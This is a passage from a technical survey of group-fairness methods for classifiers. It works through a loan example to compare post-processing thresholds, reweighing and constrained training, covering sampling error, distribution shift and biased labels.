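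*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) narrows the disagreement by showing that the scores only have to be multicalibrated, not equal to the true probabilities. Multicalibrated scores are right on average at each score value, both overall and within each of a large collection of subgroups. The collection has to include the protected groups and, for every model the lender might have trained, the people whom that model would approve. The corrected score is then about as accurate as the best fair model among those the lender might have trained.

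For demographic parity, the reason is that a classifier's error rate depends on the outcomes only through the overall repayment rate and the average repayment probability among the people it approves. If the scores have the right average among the people a competing model approves, they give the right error rate for that model, and its selection rates can be counted directly. The lender has already found the rule with the lowest error rate according to the scores among those that meet the limit, so no competing model that meets the same limit can beat it. The model in Woodworth and colleagues' example fails this condition because its prediction is wrong on average among the people who have the feature but belong to the other group. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove their main results for equal false positive rates and extend them to other criteria in an appendix. They also estimate that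 learning such scores takes about as much data and computation as solving one fair training problem directly, after which the lender can try any tolerance with little extra computation.

Cruz and Hardt (*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2023) tested whether the problem arises in practice, again for equalized odds. They trained about 11,000 models in 11 settings, using five datasets from the US census survey and one on medical spending, each covering 49,000 to 2.3 million people. On each census task they fitted 20 kinds of algorithm, each 50 times with random hyperparameters. Four were ordinary methods, and the other 16 combined these with five published fairness methods.

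According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier comparisons were flawed in two ways. They set a corrected model against a fair one built on a stronger base model, and they held the corrected model to exact equality while the other could leave a gap between groups. To remove the first problem, Cruz and Hardt undid the fairness of every model by choosing the group cut-offs that made it most accurate with no constraint, a step they called unprocessing. They then took the model with the highest accuracy after this step and corrected it to every level of disparity in increments of 0.01.

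On new data, that one corrected model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of disparity, to within the 95% confidence intervals. This held in all five census tasks, with four racial groups and with two, and on the medical data. The corrected model always used gradient boosting, but in three of the five census tasks it was a version trained with a fairness method, which apparently produced better scores. One of the strongest competing methods took about ten times as long to fit as plain gradient boosting.

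Cruz and Hardt do not dispute the mathematics of Woodworth and colleagues. They suggest that gradient boosting gives nearly correct probabilities on these tables, so the counterexamples did not arise. Their study does not cover images or text, and they left out small datasets such as COMPAS, where the scores may be much worse. The study provides strong evidence about large tabular datasets, but little about a lender with a few thousand records or a model that can use only a handful of inputs.

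There is less evidence on demographic parity. Xian and Zhao tested it in the setting where the classifier does not see the group. Training with the constraint sometimes gave higher accuracy than their correction, but in most cases it could not reach the same low disparity. They attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, since one rival method trains and combines many classifiers and the other trains two networks against each other. For regression, where the prediction is a number, *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that correcting a good ordinary model reaches the best possible worst-case rate of learning under parity. It concludes that practitioners can concentrate on the ordinary model. The result does not cover classifiers or restricted models like those in Woodworth and colleagues' example.

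*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits methods that train with a fairness constraint into two steps, one that pursues only accuracy and one that adjusts the finished predictions. In its experiments, the two-step version matched the originals almost exactly. Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of method for equalized odds on two tabular datasets, training with the constraint until the disparity fell below a set level and then correcting the scores. The combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

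*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests the correction on models trained on synthetic data, which was degraded by the random noise used to protect the privacy of the real people behind it. Correcting the predictions afterwards was the most reliable of the approaches it compared, but the methods for doing so varied in consistency. The most consistent was reject option classification, which reverses decisions close to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group, much like using a pair of shifted cut-offs. The most erratic was a method that tries to equalise error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

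## How much data the thresholds need

A lender with perfectly calibrated scores still has to estimate t from a limited number of applicants, and a different sample would give a different t. Unlike a systematic error, this random error shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate the lender can calculate in advance.

### The sampling error of a disparity

Suppose the lender applies the parity cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.34 to 1,000 new applicants, 800 from group 1 and 200 from group 0. Both groups have a true selection rate of 57.5%, but the observed rates vary by chance. If a sample contains nₐ people from group a, whose selection rate is sₐ, the observed rate has a variance of sₐ(1 − sₐ)/nₐ. The variances of the two groups add up, so the standard error of the disparity, the typical size of its random error, is

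√[s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₀(1 − s₀)/n₀] = √[0.244/800 + 0.244/200] = 0.039.

In about 95% of such samples, the lender would see a disparity between −0.077 and 0.077, although the true disparity is zero. Four-fifths of the variance in the estimated disparity comes from group 0, which makes up only a fifth of the applicants. Adding more people from group 1 barely helps, because even with a million of them, the 200 people from group 0 would leave a standard error of 0.035.

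The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,300 applicants in the usual proportions, or about 9,800 if half come from each group.

The same random error affects the rule when the lender uses the sample to search for t. The search makes the disparity zero in the sample, so the rule's true disparity differs from zero by the sampling error, which again has a standard error of 0.039. In the loan example, the disparity falls by 3.9 for each unit increase in t, so t has a standard error of 0.01. The cut-offs then have standard errors of 0.006 for group 1 and 0.025 for group 0.

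Even when accuracy is penalised for any remaining disparity, an error of 0.01 in t reduces it by only 0.02 percentage points. A thousand applicants are therefore plenty for an accurate rule but too few to make approval rates reliably equal. Adding the 28,500 unlabelled applications from the earlier example, for a total of 30,000, reduces the standard error to 0.007.

A limit on the ratio of the selection rates is harder to check when few people are selected. With 1,000 applicants, the ratio has a standard error of 0.068 when both groups are selected at a rate of 57.5%. The standard error rises to 0.13 for the lender that counts a default as three times as costly and approves 26.25% of each group.

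### The sampling error of reweighing

Reweighing involves no search, but its weights are estimated from four counts. Among 1,000 past applicants in the loan example, group 0 has 80 repayers and 120 defaulters. The log-odds of repayment in this group have a standard error of √(1/80 + 1/120) = 0.144, so the estimated odds are typically off by about 14%. Reweighing divides these odds by the overall odds, which include the same 200 people, so a little of the error cancels and 13% remains.

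The weights are 1.40 for repayers, with a standard error of 0.11, and 0.73 for defaulters, with a standard error of 0.04. Errors of that size move the implied cut-off of 0.344 by about 0.03 and group 0's selection rate by about 0.04. If group 0's probabilities were all between 0.3 and 0.5, the same error in the cut-off would move its selection rate by about 0.15.

Group 1's cut-off tends to err in the opposite direction, so the disparity has a standard error of 0.046, compared with 0.039 for a search among 1,000 people. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 21,600 past applicants with known outcomes. More data would not remove the disparity that the reweighing formula itself leaves.

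### The fastest possible rate of learning

In the paper that introduces FairBayes-DDP+, Zeng and colleagues ask how quickly any method could learn the best fair rule. They measure failure by the fairness-aware excess risk, which adds to a rule's extra errors a charge of t for each unit of disparity beyond the tolerance. For every method, they consider the population on which it does worst, among all those that meet certain smoothness conditions. The minimax rate is the speed at which this worst case shrinks for the best method. When the tolerance forces the lender to change its decisions, the excess risk is at least a constant times

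n^(−(γ + 1)β/(2β + d)) + n^(−(γ + 1)/(2γ)),

where n is the number of people in the data, d is the number of features, and β measures how smoothly the outcome probability changes with the features. The margin exponent γ is larger when fewer people have probabilities near the cut-offs.

The first term comes from errors in the estimated outcome probabilities and also appears in classification without a fairness limit. The second comes from the error in t. Moving t by a small ε changes the disparity by roughly ε^γ. With a sample of n people, the lender can measure the disparity only to within about 1/√n, so it can't distinguish values of t closer together than about n^(−1/(2γ)). The excess risk grows as the error in t raised to the power γ + 1, which gives the second term.

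In the loan example γ is 1, so a sample four times as large halves the error in t. If γ were 3, halving it would take a sample 64 times as large, because so few people would be near the cut-offs that moving the cut-offs would change hardly any decisions. The disparity would then be nearly flat in t, and many values of t would fit the sample about equally well. If the density near the cut-offs in the loan example were a quarter of what it is, the standard error of t would rise from 0.01 to 0.04, and the expected loss from 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points. When group 0's probabilities are all between 0.3 and 0.5, many people are near the cut-offs and the standard error of t is only 0.003, although errors in the scores do more damage in that case.

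(The paper gives the minimum number of people near the cut-offs an exponent of 1/γ, which contradicts its own upper limit when γ is above 1. The rate follows if the exponent is γ.)

The second term is larger only if γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β). With 12 features and β = 1, γ would have to be above 7. With γ = 1, the first term shrinks as n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as much data, while the second shrinks as 1/n. To improve accuracy, a lender with many features should therefore work on its scores rather than on t.

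The second term disappears when the unconstrained rule is already within the tolerance, because t is then zero. It also disappears when many people have the same probability and the disparity jumps past the tolerance at the correct t, because even a modest sample is enough to locate a large jump.

### FairBayes-DDP+

FairBayes-DDP+ reaches the minimax rate by adding two steps to the plug-in rule. One checks for jumps in the disparity as t varies. The method finds the t at which the measured disparity falls below the tolerance δ, then does the same for a slightly looser limit, δ + Δ, and a slightly tighter one, δ − Δ. If the t for the looser limit is almost the same as the t for δ, the disparity probably jumps there, and the method uses the t for the looser limit. Otherwise, it makes the same comparison with the tighter limit, and if neither is close, it keeps the t for δ. Both Δ and the distance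 that counts as "almost the same" shrink slowly as the sample grows.

The other step is to set the offset, the width of the band around each cut-off within which the method uses its lottery. Zeng and colleagues prove that with suitable bands, the disparity exceeds the tolerance by at most a term of order 1/√n, with probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses. As the sample grows, wider bands make the disparity fall faster but the excess risk fall more slowly.

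Where there are no ties, the two steps can reduce accuracy in a small sample. With 1,000 applicants from the loan example and the settings of the paper's simulation, the method treats the ordinary slope of the disparity as a jump and estimates t at about 0.051 instead of 0.064. The bands extend 0.047 on either side of group 1's cut-off and 0.066 on either side of group 0's. The lottery still produces parity, at an approval rate of 52.7%, but it approves a random 46% of the group 0 members with probabilities between 0.31 and 0.44. Parity then adds 1.1 points of error instead of 0.8. One formula for the cut-offs in this paper again omits the 2.

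The simulation used two features and two groups of equal size, for which the best rule under parity selects half of each group. The disparity then has a standard error of 1/√n, and its absolute value averages about 0.8/√n.

| People in the training data | Excess risk | Average disparity | 0.8/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| 1,600 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
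| 6,400 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 12,800 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Sampling error accounts for nearly all of the disparity. (The paper gives the size of the test set as 1,000, but a sample that small would show an average disparity of about 0.025 even for a perfect rule, so the real one must have been larger.)

On the Adult census file, the method used only age, years of education and weekly working hours as features.

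| Tolerance | Disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 79.1% |
| 0.04 | 0.033 | 79.7% |
| 0.08 | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| 0.12 | 0.115 | 80.7% |

The standard deviations of the disparity are only 0.002 to 0.003, but they understate the uncertainty, whether the experiment had 1,000 repetitions, as in the table's caption, or 50, as in its description. According to the paper, the repetitions differed only in how the training program picked its batches, and the same people were in the data each time. In their other paper, where every repetition used a new random split of Adult, the standard deviation for separate cut-offs was 0.011 at a tolerance of 0.08.

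At exact parity, the bias scores of Chen and colleagues and the optimal transport method of Xian and colleagues did practically as well. Both reached 79.0% accuracy, with disparities of 0.007 and 0.008. Two methods that impose fairness during training left disparities of 0.039 and 0.055. The refinements of FairBayes-DDP+ matter for the theory and for tied scores, but made little difference on this file.

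### Estimating the best achievable trade-off

A lender may also want to know how close its classifier comes to the best possible one. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* estimates the lowest possible error at each level of disparity without any training. It needs only each person's group and soft label, which is their probability of a positive outcome.

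The method splits the soft labels into two parts. It uses one part to estimate the group shares and hence the two cut-offs for a given t. In the other part it counts the selection rates and computes the expected error, adding 1 − c for each person above the cut-off and c for each person below it, where c is the soft label. It then repeats this for other values of t, which it chooses by halving an interval. (The printed search moves the wrong end of the interval when the disparity is too high, the same slip as in the 2024 preprint by Zeng and colleagues.)

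The paper proves a bound on the bias of each cut-off, the amount by which the estimate is wrong on average. For demographic parity and a fixed t, the bias for group a is at most

(t/pₐ) · √[(1 − pₐ)/(pₐN)] + 2·exp(−pₐ²N/2),

where N is the number of soft labels used for the cut-offs. With t = 0.064 and 1,000 labels, this is about 0.02 for group 0 and 0.001 for group 1. The exponential term is negligible here, but for a group that is 1% of the population it makes the bound useless until N reaches about 100,000.

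The bound is loose for the bias. The estimated share of group 0 is right on average, but the cut-off formula divides by it, so the estimated cut-off is about 0.0006 too low on average. The bound is closer to the random error, since the estimated cut-off has a standard error of 0.01. Placing group 0's cut-off within 0.01 of the correct value with 95% probability takes about 56,000 labels according to the paper's formula, but about 3,900 according to the usual normal approximation.

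These guarantees also leave out the error in t, which in the loan example moves group 0's cut-off by 0.025, more than the error in the share does. The paper acknowledges that they hold for a t fixed in advance, not for one that the search chooses using the data. It suggests either trying a fixed list of values or proving a bound that covers every t at once.

The experiments used artificial data, the Adult file, and CIFAR-10H, a set of images each labelled by about 50 people. The share of votes for a class serves as its soft label. CIFAR-10H has no demographic groups, so the researchers divided the images in two ways, for example into animals and artefacts, and treated one division as the outcome and the other as the group. Averaged over five runs, the estimated curve was below the errors of Exp-Grad, OxonFair and Fairret, and it varied the least.

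A fourth method, MIFPO, gave an even lower curve for demographic parity in almost every case. According to the paper, this is because MIFPO computes a different lower bound, which the best classifier may not reach. That is plausible, but a lower curve alone doesn't show that the estimate is better.

The soft labels for Adult came from a logistic regression, so any errors in that model carry over to the curve. If the lender's model overstated every probability's distance from 1/2 by 50%, the method would estimate the lowest unconstrained error in the loan example as 20.7% instead of 28.75%. A lender already using the best classifier would then think its error was about eight percentage points above the minimum. Calibrating the scores first guards against this.

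### Aiming below the limit

A lender that must keep its disparity under a legal or policy limit can set its tolerance below that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the lender wants to be 95% sure of meeting it. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the lender should set its tolerance to 0.1 minus 1.645 standard errors.

| Applicants in the search | Standard error | Disparity to aim for | Added error, in percentage points |
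|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 15,300 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.35 |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.41 |
| 1,000, half from each group | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.59 |

With 1,000 applicants, the margin doubles the accuracy lost to the limit. Sampling equal numbers from the two groups recovers about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the margin without increasing the sample size. The lender must then take the group shares from the real applicants, not from the sample. The extra people from group 0 must also be new, because copying the 200 it already has adds no information.

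To be 95% sure that group 0's selection rate is at least four-fifths of group 1's, a lender with 1,000 applicants has to aim for a ratio of about 0.9. Aiming for 0.9 raises the added error from 0.22 points to 0.48.

Hou and Zhang (2024) prove in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* that aiming below the tolerance by some margin lowers accuracy by roughly the margin times the size of t. In the loan example, t is 0.0384 at a tolerance of 0.1, so a margin of 0.065 should lower accuracy by about 0.25 percentage points. The actual loss is 0.30 points, because t rises as the lender aims lower.

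They also object that the fairness-aware excess risk makes fair classification look easier than it is. The loan example supports this. A lender that aims for a disparity of 0.035 when 0.1 is allowed makes 0.30 points more errors than the best rule, but the measure subtracts a credit for the unused disparity, leaving a loss of only 0.05 points. The credit fairly reflects what the lower disparity is worth at the rate t. But for a lender that has to stay under the limit, the full 0.30 points counts as a loss, and it shrinks only as fast as 1/√n.

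### Guarantees for a finite sample

The margins above rely on a normal approximation. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) replaces it with a calculation that holds for any score distribution and any model, provided that the sample and future applicants come from the same population.

FaiREE sorts the scores within each group and considers only the observed scores as cut-offs. Suppose the lender takes the 85th lowest of group 0's 200 scores. The share of all group 0 applicants below that score is unknown, but if the scores have no ties, it follows a beta distribution with a mean of 0.423 and a standard deviation of 0.035, whatever the distribution of the scores. Group 1's share also follows a known beta distribution, so FaiREE can calculate the chance that a pair of cut-offs breaks the tolerance. It discards every pair that is too likely to break it and picks the remaining pair with the lowest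 estimated error. To save time, it can use the formula for the best fair rule to match each cut-off in one group with a single cut-off in the other.

For demographic parity, each group must have at least ln(q/2)/ln(1 − δ) people, where δ is the tolerance and q the permitted chance of failure. With q = 5%, that is 36 people for a tolerance of 0.1, 72 for 0.05 and 368 for 0.01. These numbers are misleadingly small because they only ensure that some pair of cut-offs passes. With the minimum number of people, that pair is the highest score in each group, and a rule with those cut-offs rejects nearly everyone.

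When there are many candidate pairs, the one with the lowest estimated error may have passed the fairness test by luck. Li and colleagues' theorem allows for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure by the number of candidates. With 200 candidates, each would have to fail less than 0.025% of the time. In the loan example with 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of 0.1, even the parity cut-offs have a 1% chance of failing, so this correction would exclude every useful rule.

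Their experiments concern equal opportunity and equalized odds, not demographic parity. In one, they simulated 1,000 people with 60 features each, drawn from a mixture of distributions, some with many extreme values. They compared FaiREE with FairBayes, the plug-in rule from *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*. The table gives the gap in true positive rates that each method stayed below in 95% of repetitions.

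| Tolerance | FairBayes: gap | FaiREE: gap | FairBayes: accuracy | FaiREE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.265 | 0.073 | 66.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.12 | 0.297 | 0.115 | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| 0.16 | 0.316 | 0.157 | 64.6% | 66.9% |

FairBayes had an average gap of 0.117 at a tolerance of 0.08, so random error alone does not explain the excess. On Adult, over 500 random splits, FaiREE kept its gap within the tolerance and lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy compared with FairBayes. But when Li and colleagues required equalized odds with a tolerance of 0.07, FaiREE's accuracy fell to 51%.

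Hou and Zhang avoid the problem of many candidates by bounding the sampling error of the disparity for all values of t at once. The lender searches for t as usual, on people it did not use to fit the scores, but stops only when the measured disparity is below the tolerance minus this bound. The guarantee then holds for whichever t the search finds.

Hou and Zhang's proven bound is far too large to use. For groups of 800 and 200 applicants and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 20, although a disparity can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 160 million applicants. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the tightest constant, and in their experiments they use a smaller margin, √(ln(1/q)/n), which their proof does not cover.

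They tested it on equal opportunity, with a classifier that could not see the group and 1,000 people each for training and for the search. At a tolerance of 0.08, their method kept the gap below 0.091 in 95% of 100 repetitions, compared with 0.202 for the plug-in rule of Zeng and colleagues and 0.157 for the bias scores. Its error rate was 31.2%, against 27.2% for the plug-in rule and 27.8% for the bias scores, while the best possible rule at that tolerance has an error rate of 26.3%. In this test, tighter control of the gap therefore reduced accuracy by about four points.

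Part of the plug-in rule's excess came from measuring the gap with estimated probabilities of group membership, because errors in those probabilities also distorted the measurement. Hou and Zhang instead count decisions among people whose group is recorded. A group-blind lender should do the same during its search, even though it can't use group membership when it decides.

A margin reduces accuracy more when the lender can't use the group, because t is larger. In the two-district example, t is 0.114 at exact parity, compared with 0.064 for a lender that knows the group. Hou and Zhang show that for equal opportunity, t can grow in inverse proportion to the tolerance. They also prove that when the tolerance is much smaller than the sampling error, any method that guarantees fairness for every population performs badly on some of them. With a tolerance of exactly zero, there is no room for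 a margin, and the only rules certain to comply are those that ignore the features, such as approving everyone, which is wrong 44% of the time in the loan example.

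## Testing a fitted rule on new people

The margins and guarantees for a finite sample assume that future applicants come from the same population as the people in the search. But populations change, and some changes break parity, while others leave it intact but make the rule less accurate than it could be.

### When only the group shares change

Suppose group 0 grows from 20% to 40% of applicants, and repayment probabilities within each group stay the same. The cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.34 still approve 57.5% of each group, so parity holds. But the most accurate parity cut-offs are now 0.58 and 0.38, with t = 0.096. The old pair adds 1.4 percentage points of error, compared with 1.2 for the new pair.

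Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, show that parity is equivalent to a stable overall selection rate. If the groups have selection rates s₁ and s₀, the overall rate is

s₀ + p₁ · (s₁ − s₀),

a straight line in group 1's share whose slope is the disparity. The unconstrained lender approves 57.5% of all applicants when group 1 is 80% of them and 52.5% when it is 60%. The parity lender approves 57.5% in both cases, which is convenient if it has a fixed budget for loans.

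They also trained classifiers on Californian census data to predict income, with white and non-white residents as the groups, and applied them to 11 other states. Under two standard parity methods, the overall selection rate fell as the share of white residents rose. Their method, which mixes models trained on differently weighted data, stayed closest to its target rate in every state. Its selection rate still varied slightly across states, because the states differ in more than their group shares. On the Adult census file, it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the disparity was small.

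### When the people in one group change

If group 0's repayment probabilities shift from the range 0 to 0.8 up to 0.1 to 0.9, the old cut-off of 0.34 approves 70% of the group, and the disparity is −0.125. With no correction the disparity would be +0.125, so the old rule adds 0.8 percentage points of error and leaves an equally large gap in the other direction. A new search gives t = 0.032, with cut-offs of 0.52 for group 1 and 0.42 for group 0. These approve 60% of each group and add only 0.2 points of error.

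In this example the applicants themselves are stronger and the scores are still correct. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a different change, in which repayers look as they always did, defaulters do too, but their proportions within a group shift. A group's selection rate is then

π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR,

where π is the group's repayment rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of its repayers who are approved, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of its defaulters who are approved. Only π changes. At a cut-off of 0.34, group 0 has a TPR of 81.9% and an FPR of 41.2%, so each extra percentage point of repayment raises its selection rate by about 0.41 points.

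| Group 0 | Original | Stronger applicants | More repayers of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Average score | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| True probability at a score of 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Approved | 57.5% | 70% | 61.6% |
| Disparity | 0 | −0.125 | −0.041 |

The repayment rate rises by ten points in both cases, but the disparity is three times as large in one as in the other. In the last column the scores are also out of date and understate everyone's chances. In a third case, such as a sudden recession, repayment changes but the applicants' features do not. Selection rates then stay the same, so the problem can be detected only by checking outcomes.

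Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier with fixed cut-offs can satisfy parity both before and after such a change in repayment rates only if the two groups' changes are in a particular ratio. In the loan example, the difference between TPR and FPR is 0.407 in both groups, so parity continues to hold only if both repayment rates move by the same number of percentage points. (A remark in the paper gives the condition as equal proportional changes, which contradicts the theorem. If each rate fell by a tenth of its value, the loan example would have a disparity of −0.008.) Equalized odds continues to hold after any change of this kind, because TPR and FPR do not depend on how common repayment is.

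The proposed remedy is to estimate each group's new repayment rate from applications whose outcomes are unknown, update the scores by Bayes' rule, and search for cut-offs again. One way to estimate the rate is to solve the formula above for π. A selection rate of 61.6% gives (0.616 − 0.412)/0.407 = 50%, which is the correct rate.

Tests of the method used versions of the Adult file resampled to change the groups' outcome rates. With rates of 15% and 40%, the method reduced the disparity from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. With rates of 8% and 45%, the disparity fell from 0.216 to 0.006. The starting figures come from an unadapted model, so they may include disparity that the model had from the start. On artificial data, a new search on the old, uncorrected scores gave nearly as low a disparity as the full method (0.023 against 0.020). The new search achieves the parity,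 and the updated scores mainly improve accuracy.

The resampled files satisfy the method's assumption by construction, but a lender's applicants may not. If group 0's applicants had simply become stronger, the same formula would turn the selection rate of 70% into a repayment rate of 71%, when the true rate is 50%. The lender would adjust scores that were already right. To tell which change has occurred, the lender needs the outcomes of at least some recent applicants.

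### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

If the record is biased, a parity constraint can make a classifier more accurate on the true outcomes while appearing to make it worse.

In a simple version of the model in *Recovering from Biased Data*, everyone has a true repayment probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and half of each group is at 0.8. The most accurate rule approves that half, so it satisfies demographic parity. If clerks record half of group 0's repayers as defaulters, the recorded probabilities in that group become 0.4 and 0.1, and an unconstrained classifier fitted to the records rejects the whole group.

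Under parity, a classifier that rejects the upper half of group 0 must also reject the upper half of group 1. Measured against the recorded outcomes, this would add 0.6 expected errors for each person rejected in group 1 and avoid 0.2 for each person rejected in group 0. If group 1 is larger, the most accurate classifier under parity therefore approves the upper half of both groups. This is also the best rule for the true outcomes, and finding it doesn't require knowing how biased the clerks were.

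Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, work out exact conditions for such a recovery. With mislabelling alone, their condition for parity simplifies to

1 − 2e > 2r(1 − e)ν,

where e is the true probability in the lower half (0.2 here), r is group 0's share, and ν is the proportion of its repayers recorded as defaulters. If group 0 is 20% of the population, the condition holds however many repayers the clerks mislabel. If it is 60%, the condition fails once ν exceeds 0.625, and the constrained classifier rejects everybody.

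*Recovering from Biased Data* concludes that demographic parity is inadequate for mislabelled outcomes too, but this doesn't follow from its model. Mislabelling doesn't change anyone's features, so the best rule still selects the same share of each group.

A parity constraint can exclude the best rule when people are missing from the training data. In the paper's counterexample, half of each group repays, the features predict repayment perfectly, and half of group 0's repayers never enter the data. Repayers are then a third of group 0 in the data, so the best rule selects a third of group 0 and half of group 1 there, which violates parity. Sharma and Deshpande's inequalities for parity hold even in this counterexample, so they aren't sufficient for parity to recover the best rule when people are missing. The lender can avoid this problem by measuring selection rates among all applicants,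 labelled or not, because the best rule selects half of each group there.

Exact recovery also depends on nobody having a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which means a cut-off can be somewhat wrong without changing any decision. Sharma and Deshpande extend their result for equal opportunity to arbitrary populations by letting the classifier abstain on people whose probabilities are in the middle.

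Without the gap, the parity rule recovers only part of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. Suppose group 0's true repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, like group 1's, but the file records a third of group 0's repayers as defaulters. An unconstrained lender that trusts the file approves people in group 0 only if their true probability is above 0.75, which adds 1.56 points of true error. A parity rule fitted to the same file has a true cut-off of 0.536 in both groups and adds 0.16 points. Measured against the file, though, the parity rule seems to be 0.9 points less accurate than the unconstrained rule.

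A parity constraint recovers accuracy here because the groups really are equally likely to repay. In the original loan example they are not, and parity adds 0.8 points of true error. The lender can find out which case applies by checking a sample of the records against a better source, such as bank statements. If a third of group 0's repayers are recorded as defaulters, then 20 of every 60 recorded defaulters in that group actually repaid, so the lender should find about 17 repayers in a sample of 50.

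The bias may also recur. Sharma and Deshpande show that repeated rounds of mislabelling records and omitting people combine into a single distortion of the same mathematical form. If, at each of five stages, clerks mislabel a tenth of the positive records that are still correct, 41% of the truly positive records are mislabelled by the end.

### Methods compared under injected bias

In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023), Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn tested how biased training data affects nine fair classifiers. They deleted 0% to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive cases and 0% to 90% of its negative cases, in steps of 10%, for 100 combinations. In ten further settings, they changed up to 90% of the group's positive labels to negative. They trained the classifiers on each altered version of four standard datasets and one artificial one, and tested them on unaltered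 data.

Many of the classifiers became much less accurate and less fair as the damage increased. A plain logistic regression with no fairness correction was fairly stable and often fairer than those classifiers. Exponentiated gradient, which imposes fairness during training by combining many classifiers, stayed stable in both accuracy and fairness, as did reweighing and the label-bias weights of Jiang and Nachum.

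The loan example shows why missing cases have little effect on reweighing. If half of group 0's repayers are missing from the training file, an unconstrained lender's approval rate for that group falls from 37.5% to 16.7%. With reweighing, it falls only from 57.0% to 54.9%, and group 1's falls from 57.4% to 55.1%. The missing repayers halve group 0's recorded odds of repayment, but reweighing lowers that group's cut-off by nearly the same factor.

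Sharma and colleagues also prove that, for any classifier, the reweighed loss on a file with missing cases is between α²/4 and 4/α times the ordinary loss on the original population, where α is the share of the smallest cell divided by that of the largest. In the loan example α is 1/6, so the bound only places the reweighed loss between 1/144 and 24 times the original loss. This range is so wide that the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

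Stable results can still be wrong. For example, when group 0's probabilities are all between 0.3 and 0.5, reweighing misses parity by 0.21, and would do so consistently. The comparison also assumes the undamaged datasets are correct, although their records may be biased.

### Who bears the errors after reweighing

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the same weights on simulated patients with correct labels. A positive decision flags a patient as having a condition, so an error on a sick patient is a missed case. In each of 3,000 repetitions, they drew 10,000 patients per setting and tested on 30% of them. The condition's prevalence was 10% in group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A, which made up a fifth or half of the patients.

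When disease prevalence differed between the groups, reweighing roughly halved the disparity in positive decisions, for example from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Part of this reduction came from flagging fewer people in the group with more disease.

| Group with the higher prevalence | Rise in share of cases missed, in percentage points | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of patients (13.5% against 10%) | 6.1 | 82 |
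| Half of patients (13.5% against 10%) | 3.6 | 48 |
| Four-fifths of patients (10% against 7%) | 2.0 | 20 |

In the first row, the gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from a rise in the minority's rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it did not reveal this increase. The minority's rate of missed cases rose under all six types of classifier, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With a decision tree, the groups had almost equal rates before reweighing and a gap of 4.3 points afterward.

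Reweighing moves the minority's cut-off further than the majority's because the majority dominates the overall odds. The most accurate parity rule also moves the smaller group's cut-off further. Reweighing removed only half of the disparity, so full parity would probably have caused more missed cases in the minority. These missed cases therefore come from equalising selection rates when true prevalence differs, and a better parity method would not avoid them.

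Biased labels can reverse the conclusion. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may record less often in minority patients because they screen those patients less. The minority's prevalence then looks lower than it is, and reweighing raises the group's predicted risk, which may bring it closer to the true risk. The paper's simulations don't include this case.

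### Corrections to a college's early warning system

Buying a model limits the corrections its user can make. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a Canadian college that buys software to predict which new students will complete their programmes. Advisers contact the students it flags as unlikely to finish. The researchers couldn't modify the vendor's model, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and applied six published corrections without changing the replica. They tested the corrections on 42,138 students whose records they had not used for fitting or tuning.

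The table compares domestic students (58% of the test set) with international students (42%). A positive decision means the model predicts success, so no adviser calls the student.

| Correction | Relation to the rules derived here | Domestic, positive | International, positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after calibration | Starting point | 75.6% | 91.6% |
| GetFair | One cut-off for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% |
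| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibration by group only | 75.6% | 91.6% |
| Reject option | Cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6, with no search for t | 71.3% | 92.1% |
| Bias scores | Chen and colleagues' score, aimed at error rates instead of parity | 75.6% | 91.2% |
| Bias mitigation | None | 75.6% | 95.6% |
| Group-balanced cut-offs | Group thresholds, with the common rate fixed at 50% | 47.0% | 43.6% |

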